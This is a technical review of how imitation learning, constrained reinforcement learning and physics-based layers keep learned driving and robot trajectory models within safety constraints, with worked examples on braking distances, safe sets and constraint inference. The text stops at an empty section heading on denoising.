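# Using physics and simulators to keep learned trajectory models within safety constraints: imitation learning, constrained reinforcement learning and model-based methods compared

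## Trajectory models, simulators and the three families of methods

A learned trajectory model is a neural network that outputs or predicts a sequence of future states or actions, such as the path of a car over the next few seconds or the motion of a robot arm. Even when trained on good data, the network can produce a path that clips a kerb or needs a tighter turn than the steering can make. A safety constraint is a condition that the motion must meet regardless of what the network has learned, such as staying on the road or keeping a minimum distance from pedestrians.

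Three families of methods aim to make trajectory models obey such conditions. Imitation learning copies an expert's recorded behaviour. Constrained reinforcement learning improves behaviour by trial and error while keeping violations under a limit. Model-based methods use equations, or a learned substitute for them, to predict what an action will lead to, and choose actions based on those predictions. Most of the experiments come from driving, racing and robot benchmarks.

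### From sensor data to a path

The driving benchmark *NAVSIM* (2024) sets a typical task. The network receives images from eight cameras, a point cloud from five lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light), the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, straight on or right. It returns a sequence of poses, each a position with a heading, for the next four seconds. At two poses a second, the rate of the benchmark's data, that makes eight. For a car slowing into a left turn from 8 metres a second, the positions could be these, in metres ahead and metres to the left:

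(3.9, 0.0), (7.6, 0.1), (11.0, 0.5), (14.1, 1.4), (16.8, 2.9), (18.9, 4.9), (20.4, 7.3), (21.2, 10.0)

The spacing between the points in the list gives the car's speed. The car covers 3.9 metres in the first half-second, which is 7.8 metres per second, and 2.8 metres in the last, which is 5.6 metres per second. How the path through the points bends gives the steering. An engineer can therefore check many safety conditions from the list before the car moves.

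A controller then turns the list into steering and acceleration commands, ten times a second in *NAVSIM*. The car need not follow each plan to its end. In *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), it executes only the first part and then replans from the newest observation. The network and controller together form the policy, the complete rule that maps observations to actions.

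### Behaviour cloning and distribution shift

The simplest way to train such a network is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on an expert's recorded states and actions. The data consist of $N$ pairs: an observation $o_i$ and the expert's next action or path $y_i$. Training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that make the average mismatch as small as possible, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write as

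$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the network's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. For waypoints, the loss is usually a distance, such as the squared gap between predicted and recorded positions. Some newer networks output a trajectory as a sequence of discrete tokens, as language models do with text. Their loss penalises assigning a low probability to the expert's token.

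The learned objective here, meaning the quantity that training optimises, is closeness to the expert and does not include safety. A plan that runs 30 centimetres to the left of the expert's path has the same squared error as one that runs 30 centimetres to the right, even if there is a wall on the right.

A further problem arises whatever loss is chosen. The formula averages over observations from the expert's drives, but once the network drives, its own earlier outputs determine what its cameras record next. If the car drifts a little towards the edge of the lane, the cameras record the road from a position that careful human drivers seldom took, the network's output there is less accurate, and the car drifts further. This gap between the states in the training data and the states the model reaches when it acts is called distribution shift.

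*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic estimate of how a cloned policy's mistakes accumulate. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's states, its expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can reach $T^2\epsilon$, compared with $T\epsilon$ if errors were independent. The extra factor of $T$ arises because one mistake can leave the policy in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run. With an error rate of one in a thousand, over twenty seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, independent errors would give 0.2 expected mistakes, while the bound allows 40.

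To remedy this, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to $T$, provided the expert could recover from the learner's errors within a few steps.

Theorists are still working out how fast error must grow when the learner cannot query an expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic term and achieve linear growth too, given a logarithmic loss, a deterministic expert and a single policy used at every time step.

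That result is of limited use for driving because it relies on the learner matching the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is possible for a chess move but not for a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps, even in stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations do not distinguish, built so that a policy that copies the expert well in one destabilises the other.

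These are worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid them. It helps to have demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, to use diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise from a random starting point, or to commit to several actions at a time. A trajectory model that follows its plan for half a second before replanning already does the last of these to a small extent.

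### Open loop and closed loop

Open-loop tests, the easiest kind to run, cannot reveal distribution shift. The evaluator compares each plan with a recording, and the next frame comes from that recording whatever the model planned. In closed-loop tests, the model has to continue from wherever its actions have put it.

The difference is large in current driving models. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on ordinary turns at junctions. Four of them have scores on *NAVSIM*, where models plan from recorded frames, and 86–95% of their turn plans succeeded there. All six then drove for themselves in photorealistic simulators reconstructed from real drives. They passed 36% of the turns on average, and the best model passed 68%, even though the pass rule was more lenient than *NAVSIM*'s. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100%.

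The shift is visible in one model from that study. At recorded positions inside a junction, its planned position two seconds ahead fell outside a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames. This rose to 12% when the model continued from its own states. Small errors can cause failures. Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4° at the junction entry for three models. In the direction each model handled worse, the rotation made it fail roughly a fifth to a third of the turns it otherwise passed. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect. On straight road most models steered a drifting car back, so whether errors compound depends on whether the model has learned to recover in the place where they occur.

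Many tests sit between open and closed loop. *NAVSIM* simulates the car's motion but holds the plan fixed for the full four seconds. *DriveE2E* (2025) lets the model replan from simulated observations while other road users repeat their recorded movements (log replay). Log replay keeps the traffic realistic until the car does something its human driver did not. For example, if the car brakes early, the recorded vehicle behind does not slow down. Full closed-loop tests have weaknesses too, because their scores also depend on the controller and the simulator's dynamics (*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

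### Rewards, costs and a budget

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's example with a score. Its standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, for instance the positions and speeds of all vehicles nearby
- a set of actions $A$, such as steering angles and accelerations
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$
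- a reward $r(s,a)$, such as metres of progress along the route
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Real driving fits this definition loosely because cameras do not record what is behind a parked van, so *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a version in which the policy receives only partial observations of the state.

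A constrained MDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$, a number that records violations, and a budget $d$, the most cost allowed. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. With a single cost, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

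The standard formula limits the expected cost, which is weaker than forbidding the unsafe event. If the cost is 1 for every time step the car spends off the road, with no discounting, a budget of $d=1$ allows an average of one such step per drive. Ten drives meet this budget exactly if nine have no off-road steps and one has ten. Stricter kinds of constraint exist for cases where the event must be forbidden.

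The main difference from behaviour cloning is that the averages, written $\mathbb{E}_\pi$, run over states that the policy itself reaches. The objective therefore has no mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's. However, training requires running an unfinished policy many times and recording what happens.

### Equations, simulators and world models

In each such run, called a rollout, the policy picks an action, receives the next state, and repeats the cycle until the run ends. The next state can come from driving on a real road, where mistakes cause damage and can't be undone, or from a physics equation, a simulator or a world model.

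A physics equation is given in advance. The kinematic bicycle model, which *NAVSIM* uses to move its car, treats the vehicle as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. Its heading $\phi$ changes in each time step $\Delta t$ according to

$$\phi_{t+1}=\phi_t+\frac{v_t}{L}\tan(\delta_t)\,\Delta t$$

where $v$ is the speed, $L$ the distance between the axles and $\delta$ the steering angle. A rollout here is arithmetic: start from the present state, insert the planned actions one after another, and read off the path. It gives the motion of the car alone, without the pedestrian or the lorry, and the equation assumes that the tyres do not slip.

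A simulator is a program that a policy can act in. It usually contains equations like this one, along with a map, other road users and often artificial camera images. In a rollout, the policy sends an action and the program returns the next state and observation. Any contacts and collisions happen inside the program. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can build simulators from equations, hand-written rules, recorded data or learned parts. This choice affects how far one can trust the simulator. Developers can state the conditions under which a physics simulator's equations hold, while the reliability of a learned simulator depends on what its training data covered.

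A world model is a learned model of how the environment changes in response to actions. The term has loose uses, as Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, complains, but the core meaning is a network that takes a state and an action and returns a distribution over next states. Often the "state" is a compressed code that the network has developed for itself. A rollout in a world model is imagined: the network predicts a state, the policy acts on the prediction, and the result goes back into the network as input. Errors can therefore build up from step to step, much as they do in a cloned policy. (Oh reserves "rollout" for imagined runs. Writers on imitation and driving use it for simulated and real ones as well.)

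World models can produce convincing video without being good simulators. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, describe them as sampling from a learned distribution rather than solving physical laws. Of the 163 systems in their survey, only 6 let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters during a run. This is a serious gap for safety work, because a rule about the distance to a cyclist is hard to check without the cyclist's position.

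### Planning and training with a model

Model-based reinforcement learning uses dynamics that are either given or learned. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as reversible access to the dynamics, meaning that the algorithm can return to the same state and try a different action. Model-free methods must continue from the state the last action led to. Under this definition, using a simulator does not by itself make a method model-based, since much model-free training happens in simulators that the algorithm only runs forwards.

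A method can use the model to plan: before each decision, it simulates many candidate action sequences, scores the predicted outcomes and executes the start of the best sequence. It can also train a policy on rollouts simulated by the model, then deploy the policy without the model. Moerland and colleagues exclude pure planning over a learned model from their definition of model-based reinforcement learning, while the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) includes both uses. The textbook also warns that errors in a learned model are especially harmful when an optimiser uses it. A search for the best predicted outcome favours sequences whose outcomes the model overestimates.

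### What to ask of a method

These methods can be compared by how the constraint enters and which rollouts they need. The constraint can be a term in the training loss, a restriction built into the output, a cost with a budget, or a check at run time, and these differ in what they guarantee. Plain behaviour cloning trains without any rollouts, whereas trial-and-error learning needs a great many and depends on the quality of whatever produces them.

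Methods also differ in how they resolve conflicts between the constraint and the learned objective. Suppose the recorded drivers habitually cut a corner across a solid line, and the constraint forbids crossing it. No path can both match the recordings and satisfy the constraint. Some methods will compromise, producing a path that crosses the line slightly and departs somewhat from the recordings, and others will override the learned path altogether.

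The three families overlap, so some methods belong to more than one. A constrained MDP defines a problem without specifying how to solve it. *SafeDojo* (2026) lists model-free and model-based solvers, and *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) uses a learned world model both to plan and to train a policy for a constrained MDP. Imitation learning also overlaps with the other two families. Many driving models are trained first by behaviour cloning and then by reinforcement learning, and DAgger is an imitation learning method that requires rollouts.

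## Writing the safety requirement as a constraint

A training algorithm needs a safety requirement, such as keeping a safe distance when driving, to be written as a condition that it can compute from states and actions. Whoever writes the condition decides what it covers and how strictly it applies. If they choose the wrong condition, a method can satisfy it perfectly and still produce a crash.

### Feasibility and safety

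A trajectory is feasible if the machine can physically follow it. A car cannot turn more tightly than its steering allows, and a robot arm's motors have a maximum torque. Safety requirements determine which feasible trajectories are acceptable, and they rule out, for example, a physically possible path that hits a cyclist.

In *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories*, Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues (2024) built a planner that passes every candidate path through the kinematic bicycle model, so that the car can drive all of them. They trained it on recordings from junctions without traffic lights. In closed-loop tests, it collided in 29.6% of scenarios.

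Infeasible plans are dangerous in a different way. If a plan needs more grip than the tyres have, the car leaves the planned path and follows one that hasn't been checked for safety.

Many planners put conditions that describe the car in the same list as conditions that describe how to drive it. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the car with two equations, which tie each position to the previous speed and each speed to the previous acceleration, and a cap on acceleration of 5 m/s². The same list includes a speed limit of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) and a minimum gap of 10 metres to the vehicle in front, which are rules for driving. The difference matters when no plan meets every condition. An optimiser can allow a gap smaller than 10 metres, but if it violates an equation of motion, the car will not move as planned.

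### Four forms of constraint

Let the failure set $F$ be the states in which the failure, such as contact with another road user, has already happened. The cost $c$ and its limit $d$ are as before. $T$ is the last step of the run, and $\delta$ is a small probability.

| Form | Formula | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Limit at every step | $c(s_t,a_t)\le d$ for every $t$ | Driving within the speed limit towards a wall that the car can no longer avoid |
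| Expected total | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\big]\le d$ | Severe violations on a few drives, offset by none on the rest |
| Failure probability | $\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t\notin F\ \text{for all}\ t\le T)\ge 1-\delta$ | A crash of any severity on a fraction $\delta$ of drives |
| No failure on any run | $\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t\notin F\ \text{for all}\ t)=1$ | Any harm that $F$ leaves out, and a car that never moves |

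A limit at every step suits quantities that can cause damage instantly. Kushwaha and colleagues give the torque in a robot's joints and the altitude of a drone as examples. The limit can change from step to step, as a speed limit changes along a road. Some authors limit only the expected cost at each step, which is much weaker. If the limit is 20 m/s, half the runs may be at 22 m/s as long as the other half are at 18 m/s.

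A constrained MDP sets a budget for the expected total cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say this constraint is popular because it adds up costs exactly as the objective adds up rewards, so the two combine easily in one calculation.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a toy problem to show how widely damage can vary between runs when the limit applies only to the average. At each step a policy can go left, which adds one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right, after which neither increases. If average damage may be at most 5, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. A sixth of its runs then do no damage, and another sixth do 10 units or more. If the limit of 5 applies to every run, the optimal policy goes left exactly five times and earns the same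 average reward.

To keep the total cost within budget on every run, a policy must take into account how much of the budget is left. Wachi and colleagues describe the standard method, which turns the limit on the total into a limit at every step. It adds the remaining budget to the state, subtracts each cost as it occurs, and requires that no step's cost exceed what remains.

Limits on the probability of failure need a stated duration. A 0.1% chance of failure per step sounds small, but over 200 independent steps, or 20 seconds at ten decisions a second, it adds up to 18%. Wachi and colleagues call this form hard to optimise directly. Many methods limit the expected number of failure steps instead, because the probability of any failure can never exceed that number:

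$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t\in F\ \text{for some}\ t\le T)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbf{1}(s_t\in F)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the state is a failure and 0 otherwise. The substitute, which limits the expected number of failure steps per drive, is often stricter than necessary. If a car leaves the road on one drive in 200, for ten steps each time, the failure probability is 0.5% but the expected count is 0.05. A budget of 0.01 therefore rejects this policy, even though it meets a 1% limit on failure probability.

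A discount factor can also make the substitute too lax. At $\gamma=0.99$ and ten steps a second, a crash 20 seconds into the drive counts as only 0.13 of a crash. A policy that crashes on 7% of drives would then meet a budget of 0.01, provided each crash comes that late and ends the run.

Newer work directly optimises the probability that a whole run stays safe. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) give each run one score for whether it stayed safe from start to finish, and use many runs to estimate how changing the policy would alter the average score. They prove that, with high probability, violations during training stay within a margin that shrinks as the runs per update increase, down to a floor set by the bias of the estimates. Policies trained with their method in simulation worked on a humanoid robot and a small drone without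 retraining, although those experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

A failure probability doesn't measure how bad the failures are. To account for severity, a designer can limit the conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. In the earlier example, where only one of ten drives left the road, the worst tenth is that one drive, so the average is 10 off-road steps.

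Some failures are unacceptable even at a small probability. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) require a failure probability of exactly zero, because they argue that a cost budget allows rare catastrophes. Setting the budget to zero has the same effect as this requirement, since nonnegative costs can average zero only if they are zero with probability one.

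Such a guarantee holds only within a model of the world. If the model allows arbitrarily strong gusts of wind, however improbable, no policy can keep a drone safe with probability one. Engineers therefore assume an upper bound on disturbances, and the guarantee no longer holds if a gust exceeds it. Stricter forms of the constraint also usually reduce reward, as Wachi and colleagues note.

The designer must also decide whether the constraint applies during training. Some algorithms respect the limit while they learn, and others satisfy it only once training has converged. Violations during training do no harm in a simulator but can wreck a real robot.

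### The stopping example and the safe set

Consider a car that sees 40 metres ahead and brakes at 5 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, a car at speed $v$ needs $v^2/(2\cdot 5)$ metres to stop. It can stop within its field of view only if

$$v\le\sqrt{2\cdot 5\cdot 40}=20\ \text{m/s}$$

which is 72 km/h. Suppose that the human drivers whose recordings serve as demonstrations took this road at 22 m/s. They needed 48.4 metres to stop. Had an obstacle appeared at the edge of their view, they would have hit it at about 9 m/s. But the road was clear every time, and the recordings contain no collision.

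Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is 41 metres from a stationary obstacle, with no room to swerve. It has not hit anything, so its present state is not in $F$ and would pass a check that looked only at that state. But the car needs 90 metres to stop, so even if it brakes fully now, it will hit the obstacle at 22 m/s.

The check therefore has to ask whether the car can still avoid failure. Control theorists express this with a controlled invariant set, a set of states that a policy can stay inside for ever. In the notation of Oh and colleagues, a set $\Omega$ is controlled invariant if

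$$\text{for every } s\in\Omega \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } \operatorname{supp}P(\cdot\mid s,a)\subseteq\Omega$$

where $\operatorname{supp}P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is the set of next states that can occur after action $a$. The safe set $\Omega^*$ is the largest such set that contains no failure state. An action is safe in state $s$ if every next state that can follow it lies in $\Omega^*$.

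For a car $x$ metres from a stationary obstacle, the safe set consists of the states with $x\ge v^2/10$, and the margin is $x-v^2/10$. At 20 m/s and 40 metres the margin is zero. After one second of full braking the car is doing 15 m/s with 22.5 metres left, exactly the distance it needs to stop. The car at 30 m/s starts with a margin of −49 metres. After one second of full braking it is doing 25 m/s with 13.5 metres left, and the margin is still −49 metres. Full braking keeps the margin constant and gentler braking reduces it, so a car with a negative margin cannot return to the safe set.

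The safe set turns a requirement about the whole future into a check on the next step. A policy that starts inside $\Omega^*$ and takes only safe actions never reaches $F$.

Computing the set can require a lot of computation. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) computed it for a simple car described by two position coordinates and its heading, allowing for the worst disturbance within fixed bounds. They divided each of the three variables into 200 steps, which gives 8 million cells. Adding speed as a fourth variable at the same resolution would give 1.6 billion.

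Definitions also differ between papers. Qadri and colleagues use "backward reachable tube" for the states from which failure is inevitable. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) uses it for the states from which a car can reach a target set without a violation, so there the tube is the safe region. The paper adds that people who train by imitation often skip the calculation and trust that the expert is reliable and that the learned policy copies it accurately.

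### Physics, written rules and demonstrations

The 20 m/s limit comes from physics and two measured quantities, the braking rate and the distance the car can see. Such a constraint applies even to situations that no one has recorded, but it is only as accurate as those measurements. It also covers only what the equation describes, so the stopping formula doesn't determine who should go first at a junction.

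Written rules fill some of that gap, and a few, such as speed limits, are already formulas. Others depend on the order of events. At a stop sign, a car may cross the line only if it has already stopped, which cannot be determined from its current position and speed. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements like "avoid this region until that has happened". As Kushwaha and colleagues describe, software can convert the formula into a small state machine that records which events have occurred, and the designer adds this record to the state.

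A rule such as "keep an appropriate distance" is harder to write as a constraint, because the right distance depends on speed, traffic and weather. Drivers seem to know the right distance without being able to write down a rule for it, which is a reason to infer such constraints from demonstrations.

### Inferring a constraint from what experts avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning looks for places where experts passed up reward and concludes that something forbade them to take it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure as a loop:

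1. Train a policy to maximise a known reward under the constraints inferred so far. At the start there are none.
2. Compare its runs with the demonstrations, and mark as forbidden the places that the policy visits and the experts avoid.
3. Retrain the policy under the new constraints, and repeat until its runs match the demonstrations.

On a grid where the reward favours short routes, the first policy goes straight to the goal. If the experts took a detour, the algorithm forbids cells on the straight route. The next policy finds another shortcut, and the algorithm forbids that as well.

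For problems with a finite number of states, the survey gives a version of this search by Scobee and Sastry. Let $C$ be a candidate set of forbidden states, $\Xi_C$ all the trajectories that enter it, and $D$ the demonstrations. The algorithm looks for the set that solves

$$\max_{C}\ \log P(\Xi_C)-\alpha\,|C|\quad\text{subject to}\quad D\cap\Xi_C=\varnothing$$

$P(\Xi_C)$ is the probability that a planner using only the reward would choose one of the forbidden trajectories. A good $C$ therefore rules out trajectories that such a planner would be likely to choose. The term $\alpha|C|$ penalises large sets, and under the condition on the right, no demonstration may enter $C$.

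Because of that condition, the learned constraint permits the demonstrators' violations. If the reward is progress on the road with 40 metres of visibility, an unconstrained policy drives at 30 m/s. The demonstrators drove at 22 m/s, so the algorithm can forbid higher speeds but not 22 m/s itself, because the demonstrations contain it. The learned speed limit is therefore 22 m/s, which is 2 m/s above what the brakes can handle.

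Versions with soft constraints let some demonstrations exceed the limit, which helps when only a few drivers speed. But if all of them drive at 22 m/s, an algorithm cannot learn from the data that the limit was 20 m/s.

The penalty on size causes a different error. Several constraints can usually explain the same demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues describe choosing the smallest as a common approach. The smallest constraint leaves out any dangerous place that the reward gives no reason to visit, and a new task may lead the policy there. Lindner and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, do the opposite and treat all behaviour outside the range of the demonstrations as unsafe. This protects against unseen dangers but leaves the policy little freedom on a new task.

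Any version that generalises beyond its data has trouble with rare dangers. If no recording shows black ice, the algorithm has to extrapolate the gap needed on ice from drives on dry roads. Liu and colleagues warn that a fixed distance inferred from recordings could be "dangerously lax" in some conditions. One method in their survey, by Subramanian and colleagues, attaches a confidence level and returns a stricter constraint when demonstrations are scarce. This helps when there is too little data, but not when all the demonstrators drove too fast.

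The method can also fail if the known reward is incomplete. If drivers slowed down to save fuel and the reward counts only progress, the algorithm will wrongly infer that driving faster is prohibited.

Qadri and colleagues found that even with perfect demonstrators, the algorithm does not recover the failure set. Experts who never hit a tree also never enter a state from which a collision is unavoidable. The data do not distinguish these states from collisions, so the algorithm marks both as forbidden. They proved this for an idealised learner, then tested it with about 200 demonstrations of a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle. The forbidden region was larger for a car with weaker controls.

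An inferred constraint therefore depends on the demonstrator's vehicle. If the drivers travelling at 22 m/s could brake at 8 m/s², they needed only 30 metres to stop and were safe. A lorry that brakes at 5 m/s² would not be safe at that speed. It could still use the constraint if its planner looked ahead using the lorry's own braking limit, but a check of only the present state would pass the lorry when it was already too late to stop safely. Conversely, a constraint learned from lorries needlessly restricts an agile car.

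Despite these weaknesses, inferring a constraint can be better than inferring a penalty in the reward, even when both explain the same behaviour, because the constraint still applies when rewards change. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example with two routes, a short one worth 10 and a longer one worth 9. Experts always take the longer one, which could be explained by either a penalty of 1.5 on the short route or a ban on it. If the value of the longer route drops to 8, a policy with the penalty takes the short route, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty, while a policy with the ban still takes the longer one.

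There is little evidence that constraint inference works on real drivers, because no one knows the true constraints to compare with. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training artificial experts under limits they chose, including speed and distance limits on a simulated motorway, and testing whether algorithms could recover those limits. Success on such a test shows that an algorithm can find a rule that the demonstrators obeyed, but human drivers may not obey such a rule.

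Studies on real recordings have to use a different measure. Mobarakeh and colleagues trained a network to recognise which candidate paths would end in a collision and used it to downgrade those paths. Collisions fell from 29.6% to 22.9% of scenarios. The recordings supplied the traffic situations, but the researchers chose to define a collision as a violation. Geng and colleagues learned which movements are typical of human drivers and required their planner to stay within that range. The planner broke this learned constraint 0.0% of the time. That figure measures only compliance with the constraint the system had learned, so a limit of 22 m/s learned on the road with 40 metres of visibility could score just as well.

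## Building physics and constraints into the model's output

A constraint written as a formula can shape a trajectory while the model is producing it. This requires equations for the machine's motion and the constraint, but no simulator rollouts.

### Predicting controls instead of positions

A network that outputs positions can put them anywhere, including where no car could drive. To prevent this, engineers can have the network predict controls, meaning an acceleration $a_t$ and a steering angle $\delta_t$ for each time step, and let a fixed final layer turn these into positions. For cars, this kinematic layer often contains the bicycle model. The heading $\phi$ changes according to the steering equation given earlier, and the position $(x,y)$ of the rear axle and the speed $v$ change according to

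$$x_{t+1}=x_t+v_t\cos\phi_t\,\Delta t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+v_t\sin\phi_t\,\Delta t$$

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+a_t\,\Delta t$$

The layer starts from the car's measured state. At each time step, it clips the controls to the car's limits and then applies the equations. Because the equations are differentiable, training can compare the resulting positions with the recorded ones and pass the error back through the layer to the network, so the recordings don't need steering-angle labels.

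Cui, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions*, proposed a layer that applies vehicle motion equations to predictions of how other vehicles will move. They capped acceleration at 8 m/s² and steering at 45°. The layer reduced the share of predictions containing a turn tighter than the vehicle could make from 26% to zero. The position error six seconds ahead hardly changed (4.25 metres without the layer, 4.21 with it), but the heading error fell from 7.7° to 4.9°. A network that predicted velocities without limits did no better than one that predicted positions, so the improvement came from the equations and limits.

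The layer can also make predictions match the recordings less closely, because recordings contain impossible movements. *TPK* (Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025) limited vehicles to an acceleration of 8 m/s² and a curvature of 0.3 per metre, which is a turning radius of 3.3 metres. In Argoverse 2, a large dataset of urban traffic, 27% of the recorded trajectories broke the limits for their type of road user. Recorded vehicle accelerations reached 202 m/s², which can only be measurement noise. A network without the layer broke the limits in 88% of its predictions, probably because it had learned to imitate the noise.

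With the layer, the share was 0%, but the average error of the best of six predictions rose from 0.82 to 1.05 metres. Some of this increase was unavoidable, since even controls fitted directly to the recordings missed the recorded positions by 0.21 metres on average.

### What the bicycle model leaves out

Because the model assumes that the tyres do not slip, it ignores how much grip a turn requires. The tyres must supply a lateral acceleration of

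$$a_{\text{lat}}=\frac{v^2}{L}\tan\delta$$

For a car with a wheelbase $L$ of 2.8 metres, a steering angle of 0.3 radians (17°) and a speed of 10 m/s, the lateral acceleration is about 11 m/s². On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the tyres can supply at most $0.8\times 9.81\approx 7.8$ m/s². The layer still accepts the plan, because 0.3 radians is well within the steering range. The planned circle has a radius of 9 metres, but the tightest circle the car can drive at that speed has a radius of nearly 13 metres. The car therefore runs wide, possibly into another lane.

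The limits used by Baden and colleagues allow much more than this. A curvature of 0.3 per metre at 10 m/s requires a lateral acceleration of 30 m/s². Their 0% therefore means no prediction broke the layer's own limits, which do not include friction.

The bicycle model's limits may not matter much in ordinary driving. *Imagining The Road Ahead* (2021) describes the model as accurate as long as the vehicle is not skidding or sliding, and found that it fit the vehicles in one traffic dataset almost perfectly. The model is least reliable when a car is near the limit of its grip, as in racing and emergency manoeuvres.

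A designer can add a friction limit to the layer:

$$\sqrt{a_t^2+\Big(\frac{v_t^2}{L}\tan\delta_t\Big)^2}\ \le\ \mu g$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity. At 10 m/s this cuts the steering angle to 0.22 radians. Braking uses up grip as well, so a car that brakes at 5 m/s² has only about 6 m/s² left for turning. A dynamic model goes further and calculates the tyre forces, so it can also describe a car that has begun to slide. A kinematic layer guarantees less than a dynamic one, but a dynamic one needs to know the friction, which changes with the weather.

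Neither kind of layer prevents collisions. The planner by Mobarakeh and colleagues used a bicycle model and still collided often.

### Projecting onto the feasible set

To keep a trajectory away from obstacles, a method can replace it with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. If $\hat\tau$ is the model's trajectory and $C$ the set of feasible ones, this projection is

$$\Pi_C(\hat\tau)=\arg\min_{\tau\in C}\ \|\tau-\hat\tau\|^2$$

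The shape of $C$ determines how difficult this is. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside the set. For example, the trajectories whose waypoints all lie between two straight lane edges form a convex set. When $C$ is convex, the nearest trajectory in it is unique, a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, and standard solvers find the answer reliably.

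A post in the road makes the set of safe paths non-convex. The car may pass 2 metres to the left of the post's centre or 2 metres to the right, but the average of those two paths goes through the post. Projection moves a plan aimed 5 centimetres left of centre to the left path and one aimed 5 centimetres right of centre to the right path, so a tiny change in the network's output can move the path by 4 metres. If a solver starts on the left and a wall blocks that side, it may find no feasible path even though the right side is free. The bicycle equations are also nonlinear, so the average of two drivable trajectories need not be drivable.

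Any feasible trajectory is good enough for safety. If the solver doesn't find the one nearest to the model's original plan, the only effect is that the result is less like that plan. Safety is at risk when the solver finds no feasible trajectory in the time available.

In *Differentiable Constrained Imitation Learning for Robot Motion Planning and Control*, Diehl, Adamek and colleagues use a correction that requires less computation. Their network predicts controls, and the bicycle model turns these into a path. The method then adjusts the controls five times, each time in the direction that most reduces the violations. They also apply this correction during training. They warn that it may not converge and can get trapped in a local minimum.

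In the driving simulator CARLA, a network with only a kinematic layer succeeded on 76% of 25 routes through an unfamiliar town without other traffic. Adding the correction raised this to 96%. A network trained with a penalty for violations, but with neither the layer nor the correction, reached 92%, one route fewer. The correction mattered more in a test with a small robot among round obstacles, where the corrected network had no collisions in 76 runs, compared with five for the penalised network and three for plain imitation. In CARLA, computing time per plan rose from 37 milliseconds for plain imitation to 119 for the corrected network.

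This kind of correction still works when no feasible trajectory exists. Diehl and colleagues placed the car in the wrong lane, where it violated the constraint from the start. Some exact solvers return no solution in that situation, but the gradient steps reduced the violation and brought the car back to its own lane.

### One denoising step, three ways

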